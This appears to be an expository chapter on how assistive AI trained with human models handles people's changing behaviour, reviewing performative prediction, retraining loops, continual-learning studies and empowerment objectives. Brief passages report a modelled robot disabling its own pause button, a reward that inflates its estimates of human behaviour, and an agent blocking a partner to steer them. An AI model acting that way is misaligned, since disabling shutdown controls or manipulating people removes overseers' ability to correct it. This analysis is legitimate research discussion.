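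If the cooks keep their new habit, the old examples gradually have less influence on the model. After nine rounds of 1,000 examples with the robot, the model predicts 17%, still above the correct 10%. The developer could discard the old recordings and get to 10% immediately, but would lose any information they contained about situations that have since become rare. The developer could also include the robot's version in the state, but the model would then start with no data for each new version.

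Economists know this difficulty as the Lucas critique. In the 1970s, governments used statistical models of the economy to compare policies. A model of this kind has the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, eₜ),

where y describes the economy, x includes the government's policy, e is chance, and θ is a set of numbers estimated from past data. To evaluate a new policy, economists changed x and left θ alone. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), objected that θ summarises people's decisions, which depend on what they expect to happen. A new policy changes those expectations, and θ changes with them.

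One of his examples is consumer spending. Suppose people spend a fraction k of the income they expect to last, and save any windfall. The data will then show them spending

k · V / (V + W)

of each extra dollar, where V is the variance of lasting income and W the variance of windfalls. If k = 0.9 and lasting changes make up 80% of the variation, an economist will estimate 72 cents. If the government then starts paying frequent one-off rebates and the share of lasting changes falls to 30%, people will spend only 27 cents. Their preferences are the same as before, but the old estimate is wrong under the new policy.

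Lucas also discussed retraining. Economic forecasters were already refitting their equations often, ignoring data from before 1947 and correcting their forecasts by the size of recent errors. He agreed that this worked well for short-term forecasts, because people usually adapt slowly. But he argued that good short-term forecasts were no evidence that a model could predict the effects of a different policy. In the same way, a refitted human model can be accurate about cooks who work with the current robot and still be wrong about how they would respond to the next one.

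### Stable models and good models

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study what happens when a developer keeps retraining a model that influences its own data. Write θ for the model's parameters, D(θ) for the data that result from using it, and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss on an example z. A model is *stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model back:

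θ_stable = argmin over θ of E( ℓ(z; θ) ), with z drawn from D(θ_stable).

The best model is the one with the lowest loss on the data that it produces itself:

θ_best = argmin over θ of E( ℓ(z; θ) ), with z drawn from D(θ).

The data change with θ in the second formula but stay fixed in the first. Retraining solves the first problem because each round treats the latest data as fixed.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

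ε < γ / β.

Here ε measures how much the data change when the model changes, γ measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is one half, ten rounds reduce the distance to about a thousandth of its original value or less.

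If people respond too strongly to a model's predictions, retraining can make those predictions go back and forth forever. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least ½, and 1 otherwise, so the retrained model alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0. A navigation app could behave like this if it sent every driver down whichever of two roads was empty the day before.

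Another example from the paper shows how a stable model can differ from the best one. There are two kinds of coin, and the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θ for the first kind and ½ − θ for the second. The prediction affects the coins. If both of the constants that the paper leaves open are set to 0.2, the true probabilities are ½ + (0.2 + 0.2θ) and ½ − (0.2 + 0.2θ). Starting from θ = 0, retraining gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and converges to 0.25. At that point the model correctly predicts 75% heads for the first kind of coin, and its mean squared error is 0.1875. But at θ = ⅓ the error is lower, 0.1833, even though the model predicts 83% and the true figure is 77%. The exaggerated prediction makes the coins more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

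Perdomo and colleagues show that the stable model is close to the best one when the data depend only weakly on the model and the loss is well behaved. For an assistant, though, the coin example suggests that low prediction error can be the wrong goal. A robot that does all the cooking makes people very easy to predict, because they mostly stand and wait. The developer wants a high return J(π, h_π), where h_π is how people behave with robot π, and a low prediction error does not guarantee that.

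The theory also assumes that a model produces the same data no matter when the developer uses it. But a cook may behave differently in the tenth week with a robot than in the first, even if nobody has changed the robot. A 2023 survey with the same main title, *Performative Prediction*, describes extensions in which responses build up over time or people lose trust after bad predictions. Retraining still converges in the time-dependent versions if the data don't respond too strongly to the model.

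### An error that later recordings never contradict

Suppose a kitchen robot can chop vegetables itself, which earns 8 points, or hand the cook a chopping machine. The machine earns 12 points if the cook manages to use it and 2 if not. If p is the probability of success, handing it over is worth

12p + 2(1 − p) = 10p + 2,

which is more than 8 when p is above 0.6. In the original recordings ten cooks tried the machine and two succeeded, so the model predicts p = 0.2 and values the offer at 4 points. Perhaps those cooks had no instructions. With the robot there to show them how, 90% would succeed and the offer would be worth 11 points.

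The robot trained with this model never offers the machine, so none of the thousands of moments the developer records in the next round shows a cook with the machine. The refitted model still predicts 0.2, and the retrained robot still does the chopping. The model can score perfectly on every held-out test, because the tests include no case where it would be wrong. The team loses 3 points each time, for as long as the robot is in use.

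This model is stable, but so is a model that predicts 0.9, since a robot trained with it would offer the machine and see cooks succeed. Retraining can end at either model, depending on the first recordings. A theorem by Perdomo and colleagues rules out more than one stable model, but its conditions don't hold here. Raising the prediction used in training from 0.59 to 0.61 takes the robot from never offering the machine to always offering it, so a tiny change in the model causes a large change in the data.

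Retraining tends to remove the over-optimistic predictions that a robot learns to exploit when it is trained against a model, but to leave the over-pessimistic ones. If the model predicted a 0.9 chance that a cook would succeed with the machine and the true chance were 0.2, the robot would offer the machine, most cooks would fail, and the next recordings would include those failures. A penalty on uncertain predictions makes the imbalance worse over several rounds of retraining, because it keeps the robot out of situations where data are missing.

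Newer theory covers much stronger influence but does not remove the problem. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that the average outcome is the sum of a part that does not depend on the model, s(x), and a part that follows the model's own prediction f(x) with strength b. If the developer adds a penalty of size δ on large predictions, each round gives

fₜ₊₁(x) = ( s(x) + b fₜ(x) ) / (1 + δ).

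With s = 1, b = 1.5 and no penalty, predictions that start from 0 grow without limit (1, then 2.5, then 4.75). With δ = 1 they settle at 2, which is twice the true signal, but they are in the right proportion to one another if b is the same for all cases. Hardt also shows that when people's responses keep changing, the influence of the starting model can still fade, although the predictions may never settle.

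The proof holds even if the model makes some cases much rarer, as long as none disappears. A robot that never offers the machine breaks this condition.

### What deliberate trials cost

The developer can break the loop by having the robot occasionally offer the machine, even though the model's predictions favour not offering it. Suppose the robot makes 20 offers and 18 cooks succeed. Adding these to the old recordings gives 20 successes in 30 attempts, so the retrained model predicts a success rate of 0.67 and the robot starts to offer the machine. The 20 trials also scored 60 points more than they would have if the robot had done the chopping.

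But the developer does not know this in advance. If the true rate is 0.2, each offer loses 4 points and the 20 trials lose 80. The cooks who take part bear that loss, while the benefit of a success goes mostly to people who use the robot later. The points also don't count harms such as a cut finger, a ruined dinner, or a cook's loss of trust in the robot. If half of all the data had to come from random exploration, cooks would spend half their time with a robot that was not trying to help them as well as it could.

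Trials can also be too short. Suppose cooks succeed 30% of the time on their first attempt and 90% of the time after some practice. If the robot makes one offer to each of 20 cooks, about six succeed, and the model's prediction rises only to 0.27. The developer would conclude that the machine was a bad idea. To discover the benefit, the robot has to let the same people fail several times, and the model has to track how much practice each person has had.

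Some kinds of exploration burden people less. The developer can explain the trial and ask for consent, start where a failure does little harm, and spread the offers over many users if no practice is needed. The developer can also collect data from sessions with a skilled human helper. Ross and Bagnell's bound requires exploration data that cover what a good assistant would do, and a good human helper already does some of it. These sessions can't cover assistance that only a machine can give.

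### How much do people change?

Players in the 2019 Overcooked study adapted to an agent during a game. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, players gradually shifted towards deliveries over 20 games. After exclusions, 23 people each played these games in the Cramped Room kitchen with the same fixed self-play agent. Their scores stayed flat, while 18 pairs of people who played the same number of games together improved steadily. The researchers think that people with the agent probably learned too, but that the agent could do most of the work alone, which hid the improvement.

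The study used one small kitchen and one agent, so part of the change may have come from learning the game rather than about the partner.

Studies of robots designed to influence people found that the effect can wear off. Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, give the example of a self-driving car whose speed and steering affect how a nearby person drives. They showed that a common method for planning such behaviour becomes less effective over repeated interactions with the same person, because people learn to anticipate the robot's actions. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) traces this to the fixed human model in existing methods, in which people always respond to the same action in the same way. In its online and in-person studies, influence worked for a handful of interactions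 and then failed as people adapted.

Hong and colleagues' Overcooked agent blocked the way to the onions until its partner went for tomatoes. This influence might not last, because the ten people tested played only a few games each, which may have been too few for them to learn a way around it. Sagheb and colleagues found that robots kept their influence better when they deliberately made their actions harder to anticipate. This approach is questionable for an assistant, since people usually work better with a partner they can predict.

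### Systems that went through several rounds

Two experiments with the game CerealBar come closest to testing the full cycle of use and retraining with people. In the game, a leader writes instructions for a follower, and the two work together to collect sets of cards in a three-dimensional world. In both experiments, the researchers retrained the assistant directly on people's responses, without a separate human model.

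In *Continual Learning for Grounded Instruction Generation by Observing Human Following Behavior*, Kojima, Suhr and Artzi (2021) trained a system to write instructions by observing how people followed them. If a person carried out the system's plan and found the instruction correct and well written, the researchers used the instruction as a positive training example. If the person did something else but believed they had followed the instruction, the researchers paired it with what the person had done, so that the system learned what its words meant to people. Over 14 rounds, the share of tasks that people completed as intended rose from 44.7% to 79.3%.

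To check whether people had got used to the system's odd phrasing, the researchers brought back the first version in the last round. It scored about 45%, as it had at the start, so the improvement came from the system.

The second experiment reversed the roles. In *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi (2022) started with an agent trained on 8,790 instructions from games between people. Users then told the agent what to do and pressed a button to approve or disapprove while it acted. After each round, the researchers retrained it from scratch on all the data so far, giving less weight to old examples whose actions the current agent was less likely to take. Over 11 rounds, the share of instructions that the agent carried out correctly rose by 15.4 percentage points.

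In this experiment, Suhr and Artzi did find that users had adapted. Retesting the first and last versions at the end showed that roughly 3 of the 15.4 points of improvement came from the users. Users may have had more room to adapt here because they wrote the instructions, whereas in the other experiment they only followed them.

Both results are encouraging for retraining. People's behaviour changed little or moderately, and the systems improved far more than that change could explain. But the task, the goal and the assistant's role stayed the same throughout, so these users had less reason to change than a cook whose robot takes over half the work. The vocabulary of the system that wrote instructions also shrank over the rounds. Some of the phrases it lost were faulty, but a system can also drop a useful phrase after a few failures and then never collect the data that would bring it back.

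*Learning on the Job* (2022) describes a robot museum guide that learned during a long deployment how to keep visitors interested. With the learned policy, visitors' engagement stayed steady almost half the time. Before that, it was equally likely to rise, fall or stay the same. Most visitors presumably take a tour only once, so the robot could learn about people in general without any one of them having time to adapt to it. A home assistant works with the same few people for years, so they do have time to adapt. To find out how much of any improvement comes from the people rather than the assistant, its developer would have to retest them regularly with the first version.

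## What happens when the assistant maximises estimated human empowerment?

Some assistants maximise an estimate of the person's empowerment, or influence over what happens next, and get no reward for soup or any other product. Such a robot can be useful without knowing what the person wants. For example, it can clear a blocked corridor so that the person can reach any of the rooms behind it. But it still needs a human model to predict what people will do in the surroundings it has changed.

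Errors in the human model are also harder to notice when the assistant maximises empowerment. In Overcooked, the developer can count the soups that a real team serves without relying on the model. But the developer can't measure empowerment directly, and an estimate that uses the same human model the assistant trained with can rise while people lose control.

### Channel capacity and random trials

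Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. They treated the world as a communication channel in which a person's actions go in and a later state comes out. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the most information that the actions could carry about that state. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, applied the definition to assistants:

E(s) = max I(a₁, …, a_T ; s_T | s).

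Here a₁ to a_T are the person's next T actions, s_T is the state that follows them, and the maximum is over all probability distributions on action sequences. The mutual information I is the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the state. If a panel has two buttons that each reliably do something different, the capacity is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Eight such buttons give 3 bits, and a ninth that does the same as the eighth adds nothing.

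This formula counts every possible action sequence, even those nobody would choose, so its distribution is not a prediction of behaviour. The human model is reduced to a list of the actions open to the person, but that list can also be wrong. Du and colleagues give the example of a robot that operates four doors, one of which is too small for the person. A robot that doesn't know the person's size will overestimate the benefit of opening that door.

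Capacity is slow to compute, so Du and colleagues used random trials instead. In a grid world, they simulated 1,000 random continuations from a state and took the logarithm of the number of different end states. For continuous movement, they used the variance of the end positions. The simulated person acts at random, unlike real people.

The method still worked well when the main problem was a physical obstacle. In one grid-world test, a simulated person was surrounded by blocks that the robot could move. When the robot maximised the person's empowerment, the person always reached the goal. A second robot tried to infer the goal from two candidates. When neither candidate was the true goal, the person reached it in only 55% of trials, because the robot sometimes put a block on the goal. When the true goal was one of the candidates, the person always reached it, in about half as many steps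 as with the first robot.

Twenty people then played Lunar Lander with a program that could override their controls. The aim of the game is to land a spacecraft between two flags. The program's reward combined successful landings with a small bonus for the variance of the end positions. It practised for 500 games with a simulated pilot who was slow to change course, then kept learning over 50 games with each participant. People landed successfully in 33% of games, compared with 17% when the program had trained without the bonus (p < 0.0001).

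This training included the real users, so the program did not depend on a frozen human model alone. The program also helped mainly by steadying the craft, which is useful to almost any pilot. But when Du and colleagues gave the empowerment bonus too much weight, it mostly kept the craft hovering and prevented people from landing.

### Effective empowerment

A measure can also count only what people actually do with their options. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, call their version *effective empowerment*. For a person with policy h and an assistant with policy π, it is

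E(h, π) = E( Σₜ γᵗ I(bₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ) ),

where bₜ is the person's action at step t, s⁺ is a state some random number of steps later, and γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Both the average and the mutual information depend on the policies that the two of them really follow.

The assistant learns from experience how probable each later state is, with and without knowledge of the person's action. Its reward is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. Suppose each of eight buttons turns on a different lamp, and the person uses all eight equally often. Before the person presses a button, the third lamp has a one-in-eight chance of coming on. After they press the third button, that lamp is certain to come on, so the reward is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If the assistant turned on the third lamp whatever the person pressed, both probabilities would be 1 and the reward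 would be 0.

Options that nobody uses add nothing to this measure, but mistaken presses count as much as intended ones. A person who aims for the third button and hits the fifth has still determined which lamp comes on. As long as all eight buttons are pressed equally often, the measure is 3 bits whether people hit the button they intended 95% or 40% of the time.

Myers and colleagues prove that, over a long enough horizon, more effective empowerment guarantees a higher minimum for the person's average reward. The proof assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational and that their possible goals are spread evenly over all states. If people fall short of the Boltzmann model in unfamiliar situations, the guarantee doesn't apply there.

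### Power to reach goals

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, do take mistakes into account. They start from a list of goals that a person might have, each of which is a set of states. For a goal g, the person's ability to attain it from state s is

C_g(s) = 1 if s already satisfies g, and otherwise γ_h · E( C_g(s′) ),

where s′ is the next state, γ_h is a discount for delay, and C_g is 0 if the process ends without reaching g. Without discounting, C_g is simply the probability of success. The person's power is

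I(s) = log₂ Σ_g C_g(s)^ζ.

The average in the first formula uses a *goal-conditioned* human model, which predicts each action of a person whose goal is g. The assistant has to predict how well people would pursue every goal on the list, although it never guesses which goal the person has.

The exponent ζ sets how much reliability matters. Heitzig and Potham suggest a value of 2, and their axioms require it to be above 1. With ζ = 2, a person who can bring about either of two results for certain has 1 bit of power, while a person who can reach each of four goals with probability ½ has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits. Heitzig and Potham also like the symmetry of this choice, since full control over k results gives log₂ k bits and k equally likely results that the person cannot influence give −log₂ k.

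### Two buttons or eight?

Suppose an assistant can replace a two-button control panel with an eight-button one. In the recordings, people press the button they intend 95% of the time on the two-button panel. If only the buttons' results count as goals, and delay doesn't matter, their power is

log₂(2 × 0.95²) ≈ 0.85 bits.

Nobody has recorded people using the eight-button panel, and the clone predicts the same 95% accuracy on it. The assistant therefore estimates empowerment at log₂(8 × 0.95²) ≈ 2.85 bits and installs the panel. Real people find it confusing and press the right button only 40% of the time, so their actual empowerment is log₂(8 × 0.4²) ≈ 0.36 bits. The assistant has cut their empowerment by more than half, while estimating a gain of 2 bits.

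The other measures would not have prevented this mistake.

| Measure | Two buttons | Eight buttons |
|---|---|---|
| Channel capacity | 1 | 3 |
| Random trials (logarithm of the number of results) | 1 | 3 |
| Effective empowerment, all buttons used equally | 1 | 3 |
| Power to reach goals, as the clone predicts | 0.85 | 2.85 |
| Power to reach goals, real people | 0.85 | 0.36 |

Only the last measure can show that the new panel is worse, and only with an accurate human model. The result also depends on the exponent ζ. If ζ is below about 1.6, the eight-button panel would count as an improvement even if people succeeded only 40% of the time, because the number of options would outweigh their unreliability. With ζ = 2, people need to succeed at least 47.5% of the time for the new panel to score as well as the old one.

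A goal-based human model makes a smaller error here, but reaches the same decision. Heitzig and Potham analyse a Boltzmann-rational person choosing from a menu of k options, and show that the best number is roughly

k ≈ (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1),

where β is the person's degree of rationality. They present this as an advantage over channel capacity, which always favours more options. But the result is very sensitive to β. A success rate of 95% with two buttons implies e^β = 19, so the model predicts 73% success with eight buttons and recommends a panel with 18. The real success rate of 40% with eight buttons implies e^β ≈ 4.7 and a best size of about four. No single β fits both panels, and the recordings contain only one of them.

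The opposite error leads the assistant to withhold options that people could use. Suppose the human model predicts 30% success with the eight-button panel, which corresponds to log₂(8 × 0.3²) ≈ −0.47 bits. The assistant therefore keeps the old panel. If real people would succeed 90% of the time, the new panel would give them 2.70 bits. Retraining would not correct this error, just as it would not for the chopping machine that the kitchen robot never offered.

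### Overcooked with a cloned cook

Myers and colleagues tested effective empowerment in Overcooked with a behaviour-cloned cook from Laidlaw and Dragan. The assistant received no reward for soup. The table shows the team's average score with this assistant and three alternatives.

| Layout | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Random-trial method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
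| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in all three layouts, but an assistant that moved at random beat both of the older methods in Cramped Room, so they are weak baselines. Every score in Coordination Ring was very low. If each soup earned the usual 20 points, even the best team averaged less than half a soup per game.

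In one recorded game in Coordination Ring, the assistant waited until the clone had put an onion in an empty pot, then added another to the same pot, although a second pot was nearly full. Following the clone's lead made the clone's action matter more. With a real cook, this might be considerate, or it might compound a mistake the cook would rather undo. No real people took part, and Myers and colleagues acknowledge that people may behave differently from the simulated partner.

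The experiment uses a clone as the assistant's partner, but the method does not require one. The assistant learns *on-policy*, which means from games it plays with its current partner. If that partner were a real person, the data would reflect changes in the person's situations and habits, and there would be no frozen model to go out of date.

On-policy learning requires trial and error with a real person. Early in training, the assistant knows hardly anything about what empowers its partner, and it may block corridors and move plates to find out. Training the Overcooked agents that Carroll and colleagues rewarded for points would have taken hundreds of hours of human play. Du and colleagues reduced the human time needed by starting with a simulated pilot, but the early stages then again rely on a human model. On-policy learning also doesn't correct the empowerment measure itself, which would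 still give full credit for pressing the wrong buttons as long as they had an effect.

### A language model in place of the programmer

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, train an assistant on finished text instead of by trial and error. The assistant suggests code to a programmer, who can accept or reject each suggestion. The researchers reason that a programmer has little influence while typing something predictable, so the assistant should write that part and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

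To find that point, the researchers cut a finished program at a random place and asked a language model how probable the next words were. They trained the assistant to produce the longest continuation x that satisfied

−log₂ p(x | program so far) < η,

and then to stop. The language model's probability p is the human model here. It stands in for the probability that a programmer would write x.

The unpredictability of the next word is a rough substitute for effective empowerment, because it sets only an upper limit on how much that word can affect the rest of the program. A variable's name, for example, can be hard to predict and make no difference to what the program does. The model can also be wrong. If it confidently predicts that a list will be in ascending order when the programmer wants it descending, the assistant will make that decision for the programmer.

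Gemma 3 27B or Llama 3.3 70B simulated the programmer on 554 competition problems. The table shows the share of problems solved with the new method and with the best alternative. The alternatives included the untrained assistant and assistants trained on continuations of fixed or random length.

| Simulated programmer | Assistant | New method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
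| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The standard errors are about two percentage points or less, so the new method was clearly better in every row except the fifth. But these tests involved little distribution shift in the programmer's behaviour, because the model that played the programmer had also written the programs the assistant learned from.

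Ellis and colleagues then ran a study with 18 people. Each worked on one of two Python problems, first alone and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants based on Llama 3.1 8B. One assistant was trained with the new method, and the other was the same model without that training, with its suggestions limited to 20 tokens. Participants did not know which assistant was which.

Most participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the new assistant more (p = 0.015). Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's (p = 0.0002), and later deleted less of what they had accepted. More participants found its suggestions relevant, but that difference was not significant. The new assistant interrupted less, making about 208 suggestions per person instead of 333, and its suggestions were about half as long. The study did not report whether people solved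 more problems with it.

People accepted far fewer suggestions than the simulated programmers did. When the same base model was the assistant, the programmer simulated by Gemma had accepted 67% of suggestions and the one simulated by Llama 3.3 70B had accepted 32%. One likely reason is that the simulated programmers were instructed not to reject a suggestion for being minor or short. People using an editor also see suggestions while they are typing something else, and ignore most of them.

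The threshold η differed as well. In simulation it was 0.32, so the language model had to assign a continuation a probability of at least 80%. In the study with people it was 4, which lowered the minimum to about 6%. If every token has a probability of 95%, the first threshold allows 4 tokens and the second 54. Ellis and colleagues chose the higher value after a pilot in which participants tended to prefer it.

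Ellis and colleagues do not present this difference as a finding about distribution shift, and it would be weak evidence for one because the programmers, the problems and the way of working all changed together. It does show that the researchers relied on real users to choose a setting that strongly affects how much the assistant writes. All the problems were short programming exercises, and the researchers say that ordinary software may need a more robust estimate of what programmers will write.

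### Confirmation and pause buttons

In Heitzig and Potham's theory, whether some safety features exist also depends on the human model. For example, suppose a robot can ask people to confirm an order. If people give the wrong order 10% of the time and are fairly patient, the robot maximises their power by asking for one confirmation. If they give the wrong order 1% of the time, it does so by acting immediately. Now suppose people make errors in 1% of familiar orders but 10% of a new kind. If the human model applies the 1% rate to the new orders, the robot will carry them out without confirmation, and one in ten will be wrong. With a confirmation, only about one in eighty would be.

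Another example is a robot that can disable its own pause button. When the robot is paused, people lose the help it would have given, but the button gives them an extra choice. In one numerical case, people have 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot leaves the button working only if it predicts that people will press it at fewer than about one in eleven opportunities. If people would actually press it at 5% of opportunities but the human model predicts 15%, the robot disables the button, and retraining cannot correct this error either.

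### When more than one person is affected

An assistant that empowers its user can take options away from someone else. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated a robot that maximised one person's effective empowerment while a bystander moved around the same grid world. The bystander had less empowerment than with a reference robot in 27% to 96% of the generated environments, depending on the robot's abilities and objective. Both simulated people followed fixed policies, whereas a real bystander might find another route or complain. The researchers leave such adaptation to future work.

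Heitzig and Potham address this problem by combining everyone's power into one number,

P(s) = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ I_h(s)),

where the sum runs over people and ξ > 0 sets the aversion to inequality. With ξ = 1, taking one person's power from 1 bit to 0 cannot be made up for by any gain to another person who also has 1 bit. The people with the least power have the most influence on P, so errors about them do the most damage. Someone with 0.36 bits adds 0.78 to the sum. If the clone credits that person with 2.85 bits, the contribution falls to 0.14 and the assistant turns its attention to others. This could easily happen to people who are rare in the recordings.

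### Wishful thinking and soft maximisation

Heitzig and Potham warn that training the assistant's world model might produce "convenient" but inaccurate models and lead to "wishful thinking", particularly about human behaviour. The assistant's reward played no part in the clone's mistake in the panel example. It would be worse if the reward could influence the human model. Raising the predicted success rate on the eight-button panel from 40% to 95% adds 2.5 bits of estimated power without changing anything for anyone. If the developer trains the human model and the assistant together, and the reward rises with estimated power, training would favour this change.

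*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the theory, lists the parts of the human model that are open to this problem: how often people act out of habit, what their habits are, how rational they are when they do think, and what they expect of one another. If the model lets rationality vary between situations, the assistant also has an incentive to bring about situations in which people seem most rational. This is desirable when the estimates are right, but the assistant also favours situations in which it overestimates people's rationality, as with any choice among uncertain plans.

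The 2025 version deliberately makes the unrealistic assumption that people expect the robot to take the worst action it has not ruled out. This gives the robot a reason to make binding promises, for example by labelling its buttons, because the modelled people can then plan with more confidence. Real people may trust a familiar robot without any promises. If the developer corrected the model with recordings of such people, its predictions would improve, but the robot would have less reason to make promises.

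Because the human model may be wrong, Heitzig and Potham recommend *soft maximisation*. The assistant chooses each action a with a probability proportional to

2^(β_r · Q(a)),

where Q(a) is the long-term human power that it predicts after a, in bits. With β_r = 0 the assistant chooses at random, and with a very large β_r it almost always takes the action with the highest prediction. Their argument is that any measure of power will miss something important, and an assistant that pushes the measure to its maximum may sacrifice whatever is missing. The occasional lower-rated choice also gives the assistant data with which to improve its model.

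In the panel example, if power on the chosen panel is all that matters, soft maximisation has these effects:

| β_r | Chance of installing eight buttons | Average power if people succeed 40% of the time | Average power if they succeed 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.60 | 1.85 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.46 | 2.45 |
| 5 | 99.9% | 0.36 | 2.85 |

A softer choice reduces the harm the assistant does when the clone is wrong, but it also makes the assistant less helpful when the clone is right. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this trade-off. The right setting depends on how often the clone is wrong, which the developer usually doesn't know.

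Softness helps more with the opposite error, when the human model underestimates people. If the model predicts only 30% success with the eight-button panel, an assistant with β_r = 1 still installs it 29% of the time. Some people therefore get to use the panel, and data from their successes can correct the model.

The main weakness of soft maximisation is that it ignores how much data supports each prediction. A predicted gain of 2 bits has the same effect on the choice whether it is based on thousands of recordings or on none. A penalty on disagreement between several human models is meant to distinguish these cases. Soft maximisation also offers less protection when there are many untested options. At β_r = 1, the chance that the assistant installs an overrated eight-button panel rises from 80% when there is one such panel to almost 99% when there are 20 different ones, all equally overrated.

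Heitzig and Potham mention that a developer could instead give the assistant some other task, with the constraint that it must not reduce human power. This would limit what the assistant can gain from inflated estimates, but the constraint still relies on the same human model. The eight-button panel would satisfy the constraint, because the model predicts that the panel increases people's power.

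Evidence for this approach from working assistants is limited so far. In all five training runs in the 2025 paper, a robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside for a simulated person. An unlocked door helps anyone who can walk through it, so this test did not depend on predicting precisely how people would cope with something new.
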